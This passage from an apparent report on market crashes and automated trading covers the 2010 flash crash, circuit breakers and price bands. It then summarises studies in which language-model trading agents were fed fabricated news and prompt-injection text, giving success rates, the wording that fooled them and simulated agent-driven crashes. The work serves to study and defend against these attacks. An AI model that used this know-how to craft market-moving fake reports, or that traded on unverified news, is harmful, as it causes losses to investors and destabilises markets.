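The worst minutes for individual shares came after the E-Mini had started to recover. Market makers, the firms that continuously offer to buy and sell a share and profit from the difference between the two prices, had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved beyond set limits. They told the regulators' staffs that they did this because the data might be wrong, the firm might be close to its own limit on losses or positions, or the exchanges might later cancel some of the trades. Some traders saw so many prices falling together that they feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

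Some market makers switched to trading by hand, some offered worse prices and some left the market. Orders to sell at any price then used up the remaining genuine offers and reached the stub quotes, placeholder prices such as a cent or $100,000 that market makers posted to satisfy a rule requiring them always to quote a price. They never expected to trade at these prices. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, which had opened above $40, sold for one cent at about 14:47. Other shares sold for $100,000.

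The Dow fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). At the bottom, American companies had lost $862bn in market value in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010). Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 15:00. Even in the worst 20 minutes, more than 98% of the shares traded changed hands within 10% of their 14:40 price.

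Sensible limits can add up to a collapse, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten firms stand ready to buy a share. With all ten present, each large sale lowers the price by 1% of its starting level. The drop is inversely proportional to the number of firms, so with five present it is 2%. The first firm withdraws when the price is down 2%, the second at 3%, and so on up to the tenth at 11%. After two sales the price is down 2% and the first firm leaves. The third sale takes the fall to 3.1% and the second firm leaves. After the sixth sale the price is down 7.5% and only four firms remain. The eighth takes the fall to 15%, and the ninth finds no buyer. If no firm had withdrawn, nine sales would have lowered the price by 9%.

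The firms in this example all obeyed reasonable limits, but each withdrawal made the next firm more likely to reach its limit. The collapse would come sooner if the limits were closer together, which might happen if herding among language-model traders made the firms behave alike.

### When everyone stops at once

The CME's pause stopped both buying and selling. With no trades there were no new prices, so no price change could push another firm past its limit. Buyers could enter orders without the risk that the price would drop further during the pause.

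A firm that pauses alone gains time to check but still faces the market's deadline, while a market-wide pause postpones that deadline. In the payments example, suppose the bank could freeze everybody's transfers for five minutes. The thieves could not move the money until 14:10, so the chance that the fraud desk answers in time would rise from 39% to 63%, and waiting to verify would be worth $0.59m instead of $0.36m. The freeze would also delay every other customer's payments, so the bank, not the agent, should decide whether to impose it.

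The regulators' staffs credited the five-second pause with giving traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset. Nobody can investigate much in five seconds, so most of any checking must have been automatic. The evidence that the pause helped is mainly its timing in a single case. Stop Logic triggers only during an extreme move, and some extreme moves reverse by themselves. But the recovery didn't happen because the big seller had finished, since the fund company's program kept going until 14:51 and sold its other 40,000 contracts as the market rose.

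The pause covered only one contract, however, and the share market had no equivalent. At the time, a market-wide halt required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell by a little over 9%, and after 14:30 even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares that moved too quickly, but the other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this difference made matters worse. A slowdown might work when a share trades in only one place, but by 2010 several exchanges traded the same shares, so sell orders could go to exchanges with fewer buyers.

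Noll (2010), then an executive at the Nasdaq exchange group, told a Senate committee that each exchange had reported its systems worked as designed on the day of the crash. He asked for circuit breakers that would apply across all exchanges and automatically halt trading after large price moves.

### What caused the fall

The fund company's program is the best-known suspected cause, but it had sold fewer than half of its contracts when the E-Mini reached its lowest price. Other investors had sold more than it had in the same 13 minutes. A large sale that ignores price can do great damage when buyers are already scarce, and the regulators described both conditions. In a normal market, the same sale might have had little effect.

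High-frequency traders were also suspected of causing the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade, and concluded that these traders did not cause the crash and traded much as they had on earlier days. They normally buy and then sell again within minutes. On most days other traders are ready to buy from them, but on 6 May hardly any were.

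Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara argued in 2011 that the trouble had been building for hours before the crash. By their measure, orders had become so one-sided that market makers were losing money to better-informed traders and had reason to leave the market. Andersen and Bondarenko later disputed this, finding that the measure peaked after the crash and mostly reflected trading volume.

In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London-based trader, with 22 counts, including fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, just before the crash he had placed orders to sell thousands of E-Minis, planning to cancel the orders. This practice, called spoofing, is a form of information injection, because trading programs use waiting orders as evidence of how many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016. He had switched off his main program by about 14:40,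 before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders may have helped drive buyers away but cannot explain the last few minutes of the fall.

None of this could have helped a program decide what to do at 14:45. The regulators took almost five months to explain the crash, and the charges against Sarao came nearly five years after it.

### Cancelling trades afterwards

That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade more than 60% away from the share's price at 14:40, which covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Many other trades at very bad prices stood. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $17 did not get it back, although they would have if they had sold it for $15.

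Nobody knew during the crash that the line would be at 60%. This mattered to potential buyers because market makers seldom keep what they buy. Suppose a market maker buys the $40 share at $15 and sells it a moment later at $17, making $2. If the exchanges cancel the purchase but not the sale, the market maker has sold a share it does not own and must buy one at $40 to deliver it, losing $23. The purchase is therefore worthwhile only if the probability of this outcome is below 2 / (2 + 23), or 8%. Cancellation becomes more likely as the price falls, so the risk deters buyers when they are most needed.

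Cancelling a trade reverses the trade itself but not the decisions that people have already based on it. It also rewards carelessness, because someone who offers to sell a share at any price gets the share back if the sale price is absurd enough. Noll asked for cancellations to be more consistent and for regulators to address this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss.

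The rules for cancelling trades are now more predictable because a market maker can look up the thresholds before trading, which it could not do in 2010. Since 2022, exchanges have generally not reviewed trades made inside the official price bands during normal trading hours. When no bands apply, a trade in normal hours usually qualifies for cancellation if it is at least 10% away from the reference price for shares up to $25, 5% for shares between $25 and $50, and 3% for more expensive shares. These thresholds double before the opening and after the close. If a single event affects 20 or more securities, the threshold is 30%.

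### Price bands and market-wide halts

In June 2010, a month after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of trading halts for individual stocks. A 10% price move within five minutes triggered a halt, so a single mistaken trade could cause one. In November the SEC banned stub quotes and required market makers to keep their prices within a reasonable range of the market's, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. In 2012 it approved a replacement for the halts called Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents trades at extreme prices, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* explains.

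The system sets a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's share at $25, the band is 5% either way, so nobody can trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell falls to $23.75, or the highest offer to buy rises to $26.25, the share enters a "limit state". Traders then have 15 seconds to accept the offer or withdraw it. If they do neither, trading in the share pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

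| Protection | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Band for large companies and heavily traded funds above $3 | 5% from the five-minute average | No trades outside the band, then a five-minute pause if 15 seconds do not clear it |
| Band for most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Band for shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
| Market-wide halt, first and second levels | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% since the previous close, before 15:25 | 15 minutes |
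| Market-wide halt, third level | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |

The percentages double for some shares in the last 25 minutes of the day. According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), shares entered a limit state 97,195 times in 2025, but only 10,763 pauses followed, or about 11%. In nearly nine cases out of ten, blocking extreme trades for a few seconds was enough to avoid the more disruptive step of a full pause. The committee, which represents the exchanges, saw no need to change the bands.

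If the bands had existed in 2008, trading in United's shares would have stopped soon after the price fell from $11.85. Even the wider band of 10% would have put the floor at about $10.67, well above the $3 the shares reached. The five-minute pause would have ended at about 11:03, thirteen minutes before United's denial appeared on Bloomberg, but it would have left ample time to read the article and notice the old share price. The bands offer less protection when a false report moves the whole market a little. The message from the hijacked AP account, for example, moved the Dow far too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

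### More than a thousand halts in a day

The price bands performed worst on 24 August 2015. Fears about the Chinese economy had caused heavy selling around the world, and American shares opened sharply lower. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025, affecting 327 exchange-traded products among other securities. Most of these products are exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reports an estimate that ETFs accounted for more than 1,000 of the halts, or about 85%.

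Market makers estimate an ETF's value from the prices of the shares it holds. Some of those shares opened late that morning and trading in others was paused, so the estimates were unreliable. Market makers protected themselves by offering less for the funds, and some ETFs traded far below the value of their holdings. Traders would normally buy such a fund and sell the shares it holds until the gap closed, but they could not do this while trading in either the fund or those shares was paused.

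The price bands were sometimes centered on the wrong price. If nobody traded a fund in the opening auction, the system centered the band on the midpoint between the first offer to buy and the first offer to sell. Suppose a fund is worth $40 but the only early offers are to buy at $20 and to sell at $41. The midpoint is $30.50, and a 10% band then prevents anyone from paying more than $33.55. Trading in the fund would pause because its price was rising back toward normal. The SEC records that most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction, and that the exchanges changed the rule in July 2016. The system now starts from the previous day's closing price in such cases.

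This was more a failure of the reference price than of pausing itself. Gerig and Murphy found in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* that ETFs paused because trading volume jumped while those who normally supply offers pulled back. Funds that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. So the pauses did respond to a real shortage of buyers, even if badly placed bands and repeated stops then made it harder for buyers to return.

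### Selling before the halt

A halt can also do harm before it begins. A trader who expects to be unable to sell for the next 15 minutes has a reason to sell now. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a theoretical model that selling early in this way can make prices more volatile and enlarge the movement that the halt is meant to contain. Traders may also move from the main market to a smaller one before a halt that covers both, which makes the smaller one more volatile.

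Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled this "magnet effect" for a market-wide halt in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. In the model, optimistic investors borrow money to buy shares from pessimistic ones. The debt is safe enough while they can sell a few shares whenever the price slips. They can't sell during a halt, so they must reduce their debts before it begins. The buyers must be the pessimists, who will buy only at a price that suits them. As the price nears the threshold, it swings more and trading surges, so a halt becomes more likely. The possibility of a halt also lowers share prices somewhat in calmer times. The researchers found support for these predictions in market data.

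In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day when the fall reached 7%. As MIT Sloan recounts, the rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abolished it. On 7 January, the day of the second closure, the index reached the 7% threshold within a couple of minutes of trading resuming, and the market was open for about a quarter of an hour in total. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also judged the halts a failure.

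The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who failed to sell in the first minutes after reopening could expect to be unable to sell until the next day. The American thresholds are further apart, but they still triggered halts four times in March 2020. Chen has questioned whether such frequent pauses were necessary during a real economic shock. A halt is most useful when traders are acting on an error they can discover, but in March 2020 they were responding to accurate bad news about the pandemic.

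In the model, a halt can leave investors better or worse off. In an earlier abstract of the work, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the researchers conclude that a halt harms those who trade to share risk but can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare a falling market, where people sell because they expect others to sell, to a bank run. Circuit breakers are the standard tool against such market runs, though the three researchers consider them poorly understood.

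Designers can also weaken the incentive to rush. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds in theory that triggering a halt at a certain level of volatility, instead of a certain price, reduces the magnet effect. The CME's pause in 2010 had a similar advantage. It was triggered by the price change that waiting orders were about to cause, so traders had no fixed price to trade ahead of, and it lasted only five seconds, so they had little reason to fear being unable to sell. Longer halts allow more checking but give traders a stronger reason to trade before the halt begins.

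### Trading through the night

Five American exchanges began trading shares overnight on 6 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). The session runs from 21:00 to 4:00. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that overnight trading through brokers and private venues made up only 0.8% of share trading between April and June, and that analysts expect larger price swings overnight than during the day. If a false headline prompts selling at 2:00, there will be few buyers, and few people will be awake to deny the story.

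The exchanges could not extend the daytime bands overnight because an average of the last five minutes means little for a share that hardly trades. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets the bands once for the whole night, using the official close and the last sale as of 19:45 as reference prices. The lower band is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper band is 20% above the higher. For a share that closed at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from its reference price. If both reference prices are $12, 20% is only $2.40, so the $3 minimum applies and the share can move between $9 and $15. A false bankruptcy story could therefore still cut its price by a quarter.

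At night, reaching the edge of the band does not trigger an automatic pause. A daytime pause ends in an auction that brings buyers and sellers together to set a new price, but there may be hardly any of them overnight. MEMX's *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025) suggests that pauses might help for a handful of the most heavily traded shares. For any share, the exchange that lists the company can call a halt, which lasts for the rest of the overnight session. Sellers must then wait until morning, when more people are trading, even if the company denies the story within minutes.

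The overnight bands end at 4:00 and the daytime ones start at 9:30. The exchanges left this gap deliberately, because many companies publish their results early in the morning and bands based on the previous day would stop prices from adjusting to real news. Without bands, prices could also move freely on a forged announcement at 7:00. Unless the listing exchange intervened, traders would have to rely on their own limits, as they did in 2010.

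## Language-model trading agents given fabricated news

RavenPack's software scores each news article, and traders or their programs decide how to use the score. In newer agents, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) both reads the news and chooses the trade, so a false report can lead directly to an order.

Retail brokers began offering such agents in 2026. Robinhood (2026) reported in September that more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for AI agents since May, when it first let people connect their own. It also announced agents built into its app that can trade around the clock. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026), customers approve each order by default but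 will be able to let an agent trade alone from a separate account that they fund. Robinhood's count of opened accounts does not measure how many agents trade without approval.

Professional traders are more sceptical. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that they expect to keep their jobs for a while because agents could go rogue and human relationships matter. They have an interest in saying so, but experiments on such agents give their view some support.

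### One agent and fifteen stocks

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, built a small trading agent and fed it invented news. For each decision, the agent sends one request to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The request contains a stock's price and technical indicators, the agent's position and buying power, and recent news. The model replies with an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. The researchers chose a small model because news loses its trading value within minutes and the largest models cost ten to a hundred times as much per decision.

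The researchers tested the agent on 15 American stocks, including Apple, Amazon and ExxonMobil, using historical prices and no real money. They assumed an attacker who could only post text in places that the agent's news feed collects, such as X. In 3,750 trials they added false information, and in 3,000 they added instructions that tried to override the agent's own, an attack known as prompt injection. Further tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions.

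Their main measure is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the added text changes the agent's decision. For one text and one stock it is

ASR = (1/R) × Σ 1[dᵣ ≠ d₀],

where d₀ is the agent's decision without the added text, dᵣ is its decision in trial r with the text, and R is the number of trials, usually ten. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the two decisions differ and 0 if they don't. A decision here means the action and the number of shares.

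This measure counts any change in the agent's decision, whether or not it costs money. If a false report makes an agent hold when it was about to buy, the attack succeeds. The attack fails if the agent was already going to sell and the report only gives it another reason to. The rate was 0% in a separate test on agents that already owned the stock because they were going to sell with or without the false report.

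Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some changes might have been due to chance. The researchers repeated each stock's decision ten times with nothing added, and none of the 150 decisions changed. This rules out random variation, but any extra block of text might have disturbed the agent. A control with harmless extra text would have tested that directly.

False information changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials, against 14% for injected instructions. A single invented fact about a company worked best, at 79%, and vague claims about investors' mood worked worst, at 51%. The comparison slightly understates how effective injected instructions are, because a quarter of them involved misusing tools that this agent does not have. Without those, injected instructions changed the decision in 16% of trials, and false information is 3.8 times as effective instead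 of 4.5.

The gap makes sense because an order to ignore the trading rules conflicts with the agent's instructions, while acting on a report that a company is in trouble follows them. A model that does well on prompt injection tests may therefore still trade on fabricated news.

Two of the invented reports changed the decision on every stock in every trial. Repeated trials on the same stock are nearly identical, so it is safer to count each stock once. That gives 15 changes out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate as low as 78%. In a separate set of trials with invented events, 87% of the changed decisions matched the direction the false report implied.

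### Wording, labels and volume

Wang and Saxena then varied the wording of the strongest reports while keeping the claim the same. Removing the named source or the words that made the news sound urgent could cut the success rate from 100% to 0%. Adding a phrase that called the report unconfirmed cut it by 60% to 80%, and changing the length made little difference. The agent seems to have responded to how much the text looked like breaking news. The drop to 0% comes from one invented report on one stock, with five trials per wording, so it shows wording can be decisive but not how often it is.

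Although the agent could not tell whether a report was true, it could tell which company the report was about. Reports that named a different company changed its decision in only 7% of trials.

The trading mode chosen by the agent's owner also mattered. In a test on five stocks, the attack's average success rate was 70% in an aggressive mode and 28% in a conservative one. The conservative mode cut the rate to 0% on the three stocks the agent had planned to hold, but left it at 70% on the two it had planned to buy.

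In the main trials, the false item came last in the feed, under a label marking it as adversarial. A real forger would not add such a label, so the researchers repeated some trials with the item at the top as an ordinary headline.

| Model | Changed decisions, labelled | Changed decisions, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
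| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Testing only the labelled version would have suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. The label and the position changed together, so the test cannot separate their effects. It also used only three stocks and the 12 reports that had worked best on GPT-4o-mini, so the percentages do not estimate how often false news would mislead these models in general.

Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines to the feed for three stocks, and the false report still changed every decision. But the extra headlines were general market news, repeated from a list of twelve, and none of them contradicted the false report. In the real episodes of 2008 to 2026, the useful evidence was a fact that did not fit, such as the old share price in the United article. Wang and Saxena did not test whether one true report contradicting the fake would outweigh it.

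### What a text-only filter cannot do

Existing filters against prompt injection look for instructions, and a false news report contains none. Wang and Saxena argue that even a filter built to block fabricated news before the agent sees it would fail if it read only the text.

Such a filter blocks or passes a report based only on its text. A true report that an executive has been arrested and a false one can have the same words, so the filter would give both the same result. More generally, if fakes and true reports share the features that the filter uses, it can block more fakes only by blocking a similar share of true reports.

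Suppose 100 urgent reports arrive, 20 of them fake, and the filter blocks 90% of each kind. It lets through two fakes and eight true reports. A fifth of the reports that get through are still fake, so the agent has no more reason to believe any one of them than before, and it has lost 72 true reports.

The argument applies only to filters that assess one news item at a time, before anyone has verified it, using only its text. It does not apply to defences that check who sent the item, compare it with independent sources or use the agent's own market data, such as the live share price in the United case.

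The wording test is indirect evidence that fake and true reports overlap, because the source names and urgent phrases that fooled the agent are common in genuine breaking news. Running a filter on matched sets of true and false reports would give stronger evidence of how far they overlap, but Wang and Saxena did not do this. A text filter could also learn that some kinds of claim are rarely true and estimate how often each kind is, but it would still treat a true report and a false one of the same kind alike.

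### Larger models, aggregators and debates

GPT-4o, the larger version of the main model, ignored fake technical indicators and false claims that several sources agreed, because both conflicted with the real indicators it was given. Invented facts about a company, which nothing the model could see contradicted, still changed 93% of its decisions.

GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, did no better overall. The five strongest attacks changed 45% of its decisions, compared with 44% for GPT-4o. It ignored the report of an executive's arrest for the two stocks in which it had no position, but often acted on it for stocks it owned. Fake indicators changed 60% of GPT-5's decisions and none of GPT-4o's. These figures come from five stocks and three trials per attack, so small differences between the models mean little.

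The researchers also split the work among several copies of the model. In the "chain", a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader. In the "aggregator" design, three analysts look separately at the company's finances, its technical indicators and the mood of the news, and an aggregator summarises their views for the trader. In the "debate", three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

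| Design | Changed decisions | Changed decisions, measured against the design's own normal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 75% |
| Chain | 28% | 31% |
| Aggregator | 9% | 10% |
| Debate | 74% | 84% |

These trials used eight stocks, so the single agent's figure differs from the 62% in the main test. The last column matters because a design that simply trades less would look safer when the researchers compare its choices with the single agent's.

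In every design, the analysts' reports still contained the false story. The aggregator gave the trader a cautious summary that compared the story with the other evidence, and the trader usually declined to act. In the debate, analysts who had all read the same item persuaded one another to agree, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. CNBC and Reuters made the same mistake with the tariff headline in April 2025.

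The aggregator's 9% is less reassuring than it looks, because the study did not test how the design responds to urgent news that is true. It acted on only 12% of the invented company facts. If it treats true reports of the same form in the same way, it misses 88% of them. In the notation of the payments example, an agent that acts on a share a of both true and false reports gains, on average,

a × (pL − (1 − p)F)

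per report. Lowering a helps only if the bracket is negative, meaning that p is below the threshold. For the firm that could sell United at $11, the threshold was 2.4%. If more than one such report in 40 or so were true, that firm would do better with the gullible agent than with the cautious one.

The aggregator might do better on true reports than this suggests. If an executive really had been arrested, the price might already be falling, and the analyst who reads the indicators would see it. But a widely believed fake also moves the price, so a falling price is weak evidence when many agents have read the same story.

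Discussion also takes time. Wang and Saxena (2026) timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source system in which language models play analysts, risk managers and traders, in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, a review of 15 published designs for trading agents. Its fastest configuration took more than four minutes to reach a decision, whereas United's shares hit bottom three minutes after they began to plunge.

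### Letting the evidence set the size of the trade

The October study also proposes several defences that it did not test. An agent could act only on claims that the company itself has signed, such as an official filing. This would stop most forgeries, but the agent would also ignore genuine early reports, which have no signature. The agent could also require agreement between news feeds that do not copy from each other, which takes time. The most practical proposal is to let the agent act on weak evidence, but only with a small trade.

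In the study, a single false report typically led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. Suppose a program outside the model gives each report a trust score between 0 and 1 and caps the trade at that fraction of the buying power. With a score of 0.1, the agent could commit at most $2,000. A 5% loss on the trade would then be $100 instead of about $800.

This is a provisional action, so it also reduces the profit if the report is true, here to an eighth of what the agent could have earned. For an investor who cares only about average profit, a medium-sized trade is never better than both extremes, because expected profit is linear in the amount committed. That investor should trade the full amount above the threshold and nothing below it.

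Most people also want to avoid losing everything, so the best bet size depends on how strong the evidence is. Under the Kelly rule, someone who repeatedly bets at even odds and wants their money to grow as fast as possible should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of it each time, where p is the probability of winning. The stake is nothing when p is 50%, 10% when it is 55% and 80% when it is 90%.

Like the hold in the payments example, a cap makes forgery less profitable, but it has to apply to all unverified reports about a company combined. If each report could move a tenth of the money, ten reports could move all of it. The trust score must also be based on something other than a report's wording, because wording that fools the agent could also raise the score. Wang and Saxena suggest calculating it from the agent's market data, a list of company names and agreement across independent sources.

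Buying and selling need different limits. An agent that buys only a little on an unverified report keeps most of its money and can buy more if the story is confirmed. An agent that already owns the shares and may sell only a tenth of them still takes nine-tenths of the loss if the bankruptcy is real, which is almost as bad as not selling.

Limits on order size can also fail to prevent large losses. Robinhood announced in July 2026 that American customers could let agents trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In an example from the September review, an agent sells someone the right to sell it 100 shares at $100 each, and buys the right to sell them at $95, so it can lose at most $400. If a misleading message persuades the agent to skip the protective purchase, it can lose up to $9,900, even though it has placed fewer orders. The limit should therefore apply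 to the largest possible loss on the whole position.

### Counting the false alarms

A defence that blocks all news has an attack success rate of 0%, so any test of a defence must also report its false-alarm rate, the share of true news it blocks.

Two defences are hard to compare when they differ in both the share of fakes they stop and the share of true reports they block. Suppose one stops 90% of fakes and blocks 30% of true reports, while another stops 60% and blocks 5%. The first may be better at telling fakes from true reports, or it may just block more of both. Most defences have an adjustable threshold, so a tester can set both to block 5% of true reports and see which stops more fakes. Wang and Saxena ask for this comparison, preferably across the whole range of thresholds.

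The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on how common fakes are. If 20 of 1,000 urgent reports are fake, a defence that blocks 5% of true reports blocks 49 of them and stops at most 20 fakes. The defence may still be worthwhile if acting on a fake costs much more than missing a true report.

Wang and Saxena list the aggregator as a reference point for future defences, with a false-alarm rate of about 0%. But they measured that rate on unaltered feeds, which contained no true reports comparable to the fabricated ones. A cautious agent has little reason to reject routine news. A fair test needs true reports as surprising and urgent as the fakes, such as the real tariff pause announced on 9 April 2025.

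### Newer models and other measures

The October study's main results come from one small model, one set of instructions and invented English-language news about American companies. The attack texts were fixed, so a forger who adapted them to a particular agent might do better. Neither this study nor the September review tested the strongest models of late 2026, which might request confirmation more often.

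The September review tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, three newer models from the faster and cheaper ranges. Each managed 300 shares and read an invented report that the company was under investigation for its accounts. Luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two in all of them, and they nearly always sold the whole position. The models sold even though the report named no source, so the drop to 0% in the October study may not carry over to other models and situations. However, the report mentioned the SEC, and the name of an authority may be enough to make a claim look credible.

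The researchers also replayed four real hoaxes. All three models sold every time they were given the forged Emulex press release of 2000. When given the hijacked AP message or a false 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of cases. Luna held in 318 of 324 cases, and in 307 of those it wrote that the news needed confirmation. So a cheap model can be cautious about some claims, although the test did not show whether Luna would be equally cautious about a real explosion.

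Gemini's answers to the AP message show why old hoaxes make poor tests. When the text contained Barack Obama's name, as the original did, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. When the researchers replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognized the old hoax, which would not help it detect a new forgery.

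*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured profits instead of changed decisions. Its agents started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large American stocks over one month of historical prices. An agent that chose its own tools and steps earned 7.81% without news and 11.59% with real news. With fake news it earned 5.26%, less than it earned without any news.

A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% with fake news, and its portfolio never fell more than 1% below its peak. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal result, but in their other experiments agents of this kind earned only 0.9% to 1.0% without an attack, so it is hard to tell what effect the fake news had. This agent invested only 27% of its money on average, compared with 69% for the more flexible agent under the same attack. That alone would have limited its losses, whether or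 not the fake news misled it, which gives some indirect support for capping positions.

Profits can hide a successful attack. In a two-month replay by Wang and Saxena, an agent with a $10,000 account was steadily fed false good news and ended up, on average, $1,309 richer than it would otherwise have been. It had bought the shares the forger wanted it to buy, and most of them happened to rise. A good test should therefore report both the attack success rate, which shows only whether the agent was manipulated, and the resulting profit or loss.

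### Limits outside the model

The 15 designs in the September review came from 127 candidate papers. None of the 15 papers describes an agent that both records where a report came from and requires a second source before it acts. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of the seven programs enforces a limit on losses or positions outside the language model. Where the code includes a loss limit, either the model fills it in as part of its answer or the program never uses it. QuantAgent's public code lacks the risk manager that its paper describes.

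These ratings cover research designs, not the products brokers sell. A control missing from a paper may exist in practice, and none of the seven programs can place a real order until someone connects it to a broker. American rules also require brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. A customer could still lose most of a small account without reaching such a limit, so the customer's protection has to come from the account's size or from limits the agent cannot change.

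### From one agent to many

According to the October study, a single post could push thousands of agents into the same trade at once, because they read the same feeds, use a handful of models and have similar instructions. Human traders disagree more, so some buy when others want to sell. The study measured one agent at a time, so it did not test whether agents would move together in this way.

Agents can cause trouble in a market without copying each other or making identical errors. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 62% chance of selling after a false report, independently of the rest. About 620 will sell, and chance will rarely change that number by more than 30. Small random differences between agents therefore do not protect the market. The harm shrinks only if fewer of them react, some react by buying, or they trade at different times.

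Trading agents may well respond differently to the same fabricated news. In the October study, the effects of the same false text varied widely with the stock, the trading mode and what the agent already planned to do. Four models from three companies were all vulnerable, but the study did not report whether the same texts affected them on the same stocks. No one outside the brokers knows how many agents follow any one share.

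If 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 agent accounts each traded $16,000 on the same report, the total would be $24m. That is small for a large company's stock, compared with the $4.1bn the fund company sold in May 2010. But $24m could move the price a great deal in a thinly traded stock or overnight.

For their September review, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with a single stock worth $100 a share, ordinary traders who buy when the price is below that value, and up to 800 agents holding 300 shares each. Every four minutes, each agent decides whether to sell, using probabilities the researchers had measured in the real models. After a false headline, 100 agents based on DeepSeek's answers caused the price to fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. This happened in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 300 or more.

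Faster selling made the price fall further. In the same market, a program that sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. When 400 agents that together owned 120,000 shares reacted to the headline within about four minutes, the price fell by 9.6% on average. The agents' owners then sold much of their stock far below its value, although no hacker had touched their accounts.

The crash rate depends on how alike the agents are. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs, down from 100%, but 600 still did so in 97%. Giving the agents five different investing styles cut the crash rate for 200 agents to 4%, but 400 still crashed the market every time. Mixing the three models hardly helped. A market five times as deep took about five times as many agents to crash. Variety and depth therefore raise the number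 of agents needed to cause a crash but don't remove the risk.

Exchange pauses did not stop these crashes. None began in 300 runs, because the five-minute average that sets the price bands fell along with the price. Controls on the agents worked better. Requiring a second source prevented the crash entirely, but when that check failed for half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. A simple rule outside the model that froze an agent's orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall reduced the average drop from 9.6% to 1.1%. In calm hours, it also froze trading by mistake 0.6 to 2.4 times an hour for agents using DeepSeek or Gemini.

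A rule that sold an agent's shares once the agent had lost 3% set off chains of stop-loss sales that turned 400 of 450 simulated shocks into a fall of more than half. Stopping the agent at the same loss, without selling its shares, avoided this.

Freezing does less harm in the simulation than it did in the real market in 2010. The simulation's ordinary traders know that the share is worth $100 and keep buying however far the price falls, so freezing the agents mostly removes sellers, whereas the firms that stopped trading in the flash crash were the buyers. Real traders would also not know at first whether the headline was true, and some would sell. However, large firms in real markets might buy up a mispriced share faster than the simulated traders do.

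The simulation therefore supports the claim that a few hundred agents could crash a thinly traded share if they all owned it, believed the same report and acted within minutes. Brokers' records could show how often those conditions hold. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions about AI trading agents, including how the agency would deal with correlated decisions and herding.

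## Impostors with urgent requests for data, freight and money

Some urgent messages are requests from impostors, who pretend to be someone whose requests the recipient would normally grant. An agent that sells shares on a false headline can buy them back, even if the price is worse, but granting an impostor's request is often hard to undo. A phone company that gives a stalker a woman's address cannot take it back, a warehouse that loads a truck for a thief seldom recovers the goods, and money sent to a fraudster can disappear within minutes.

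### Data without a warrant

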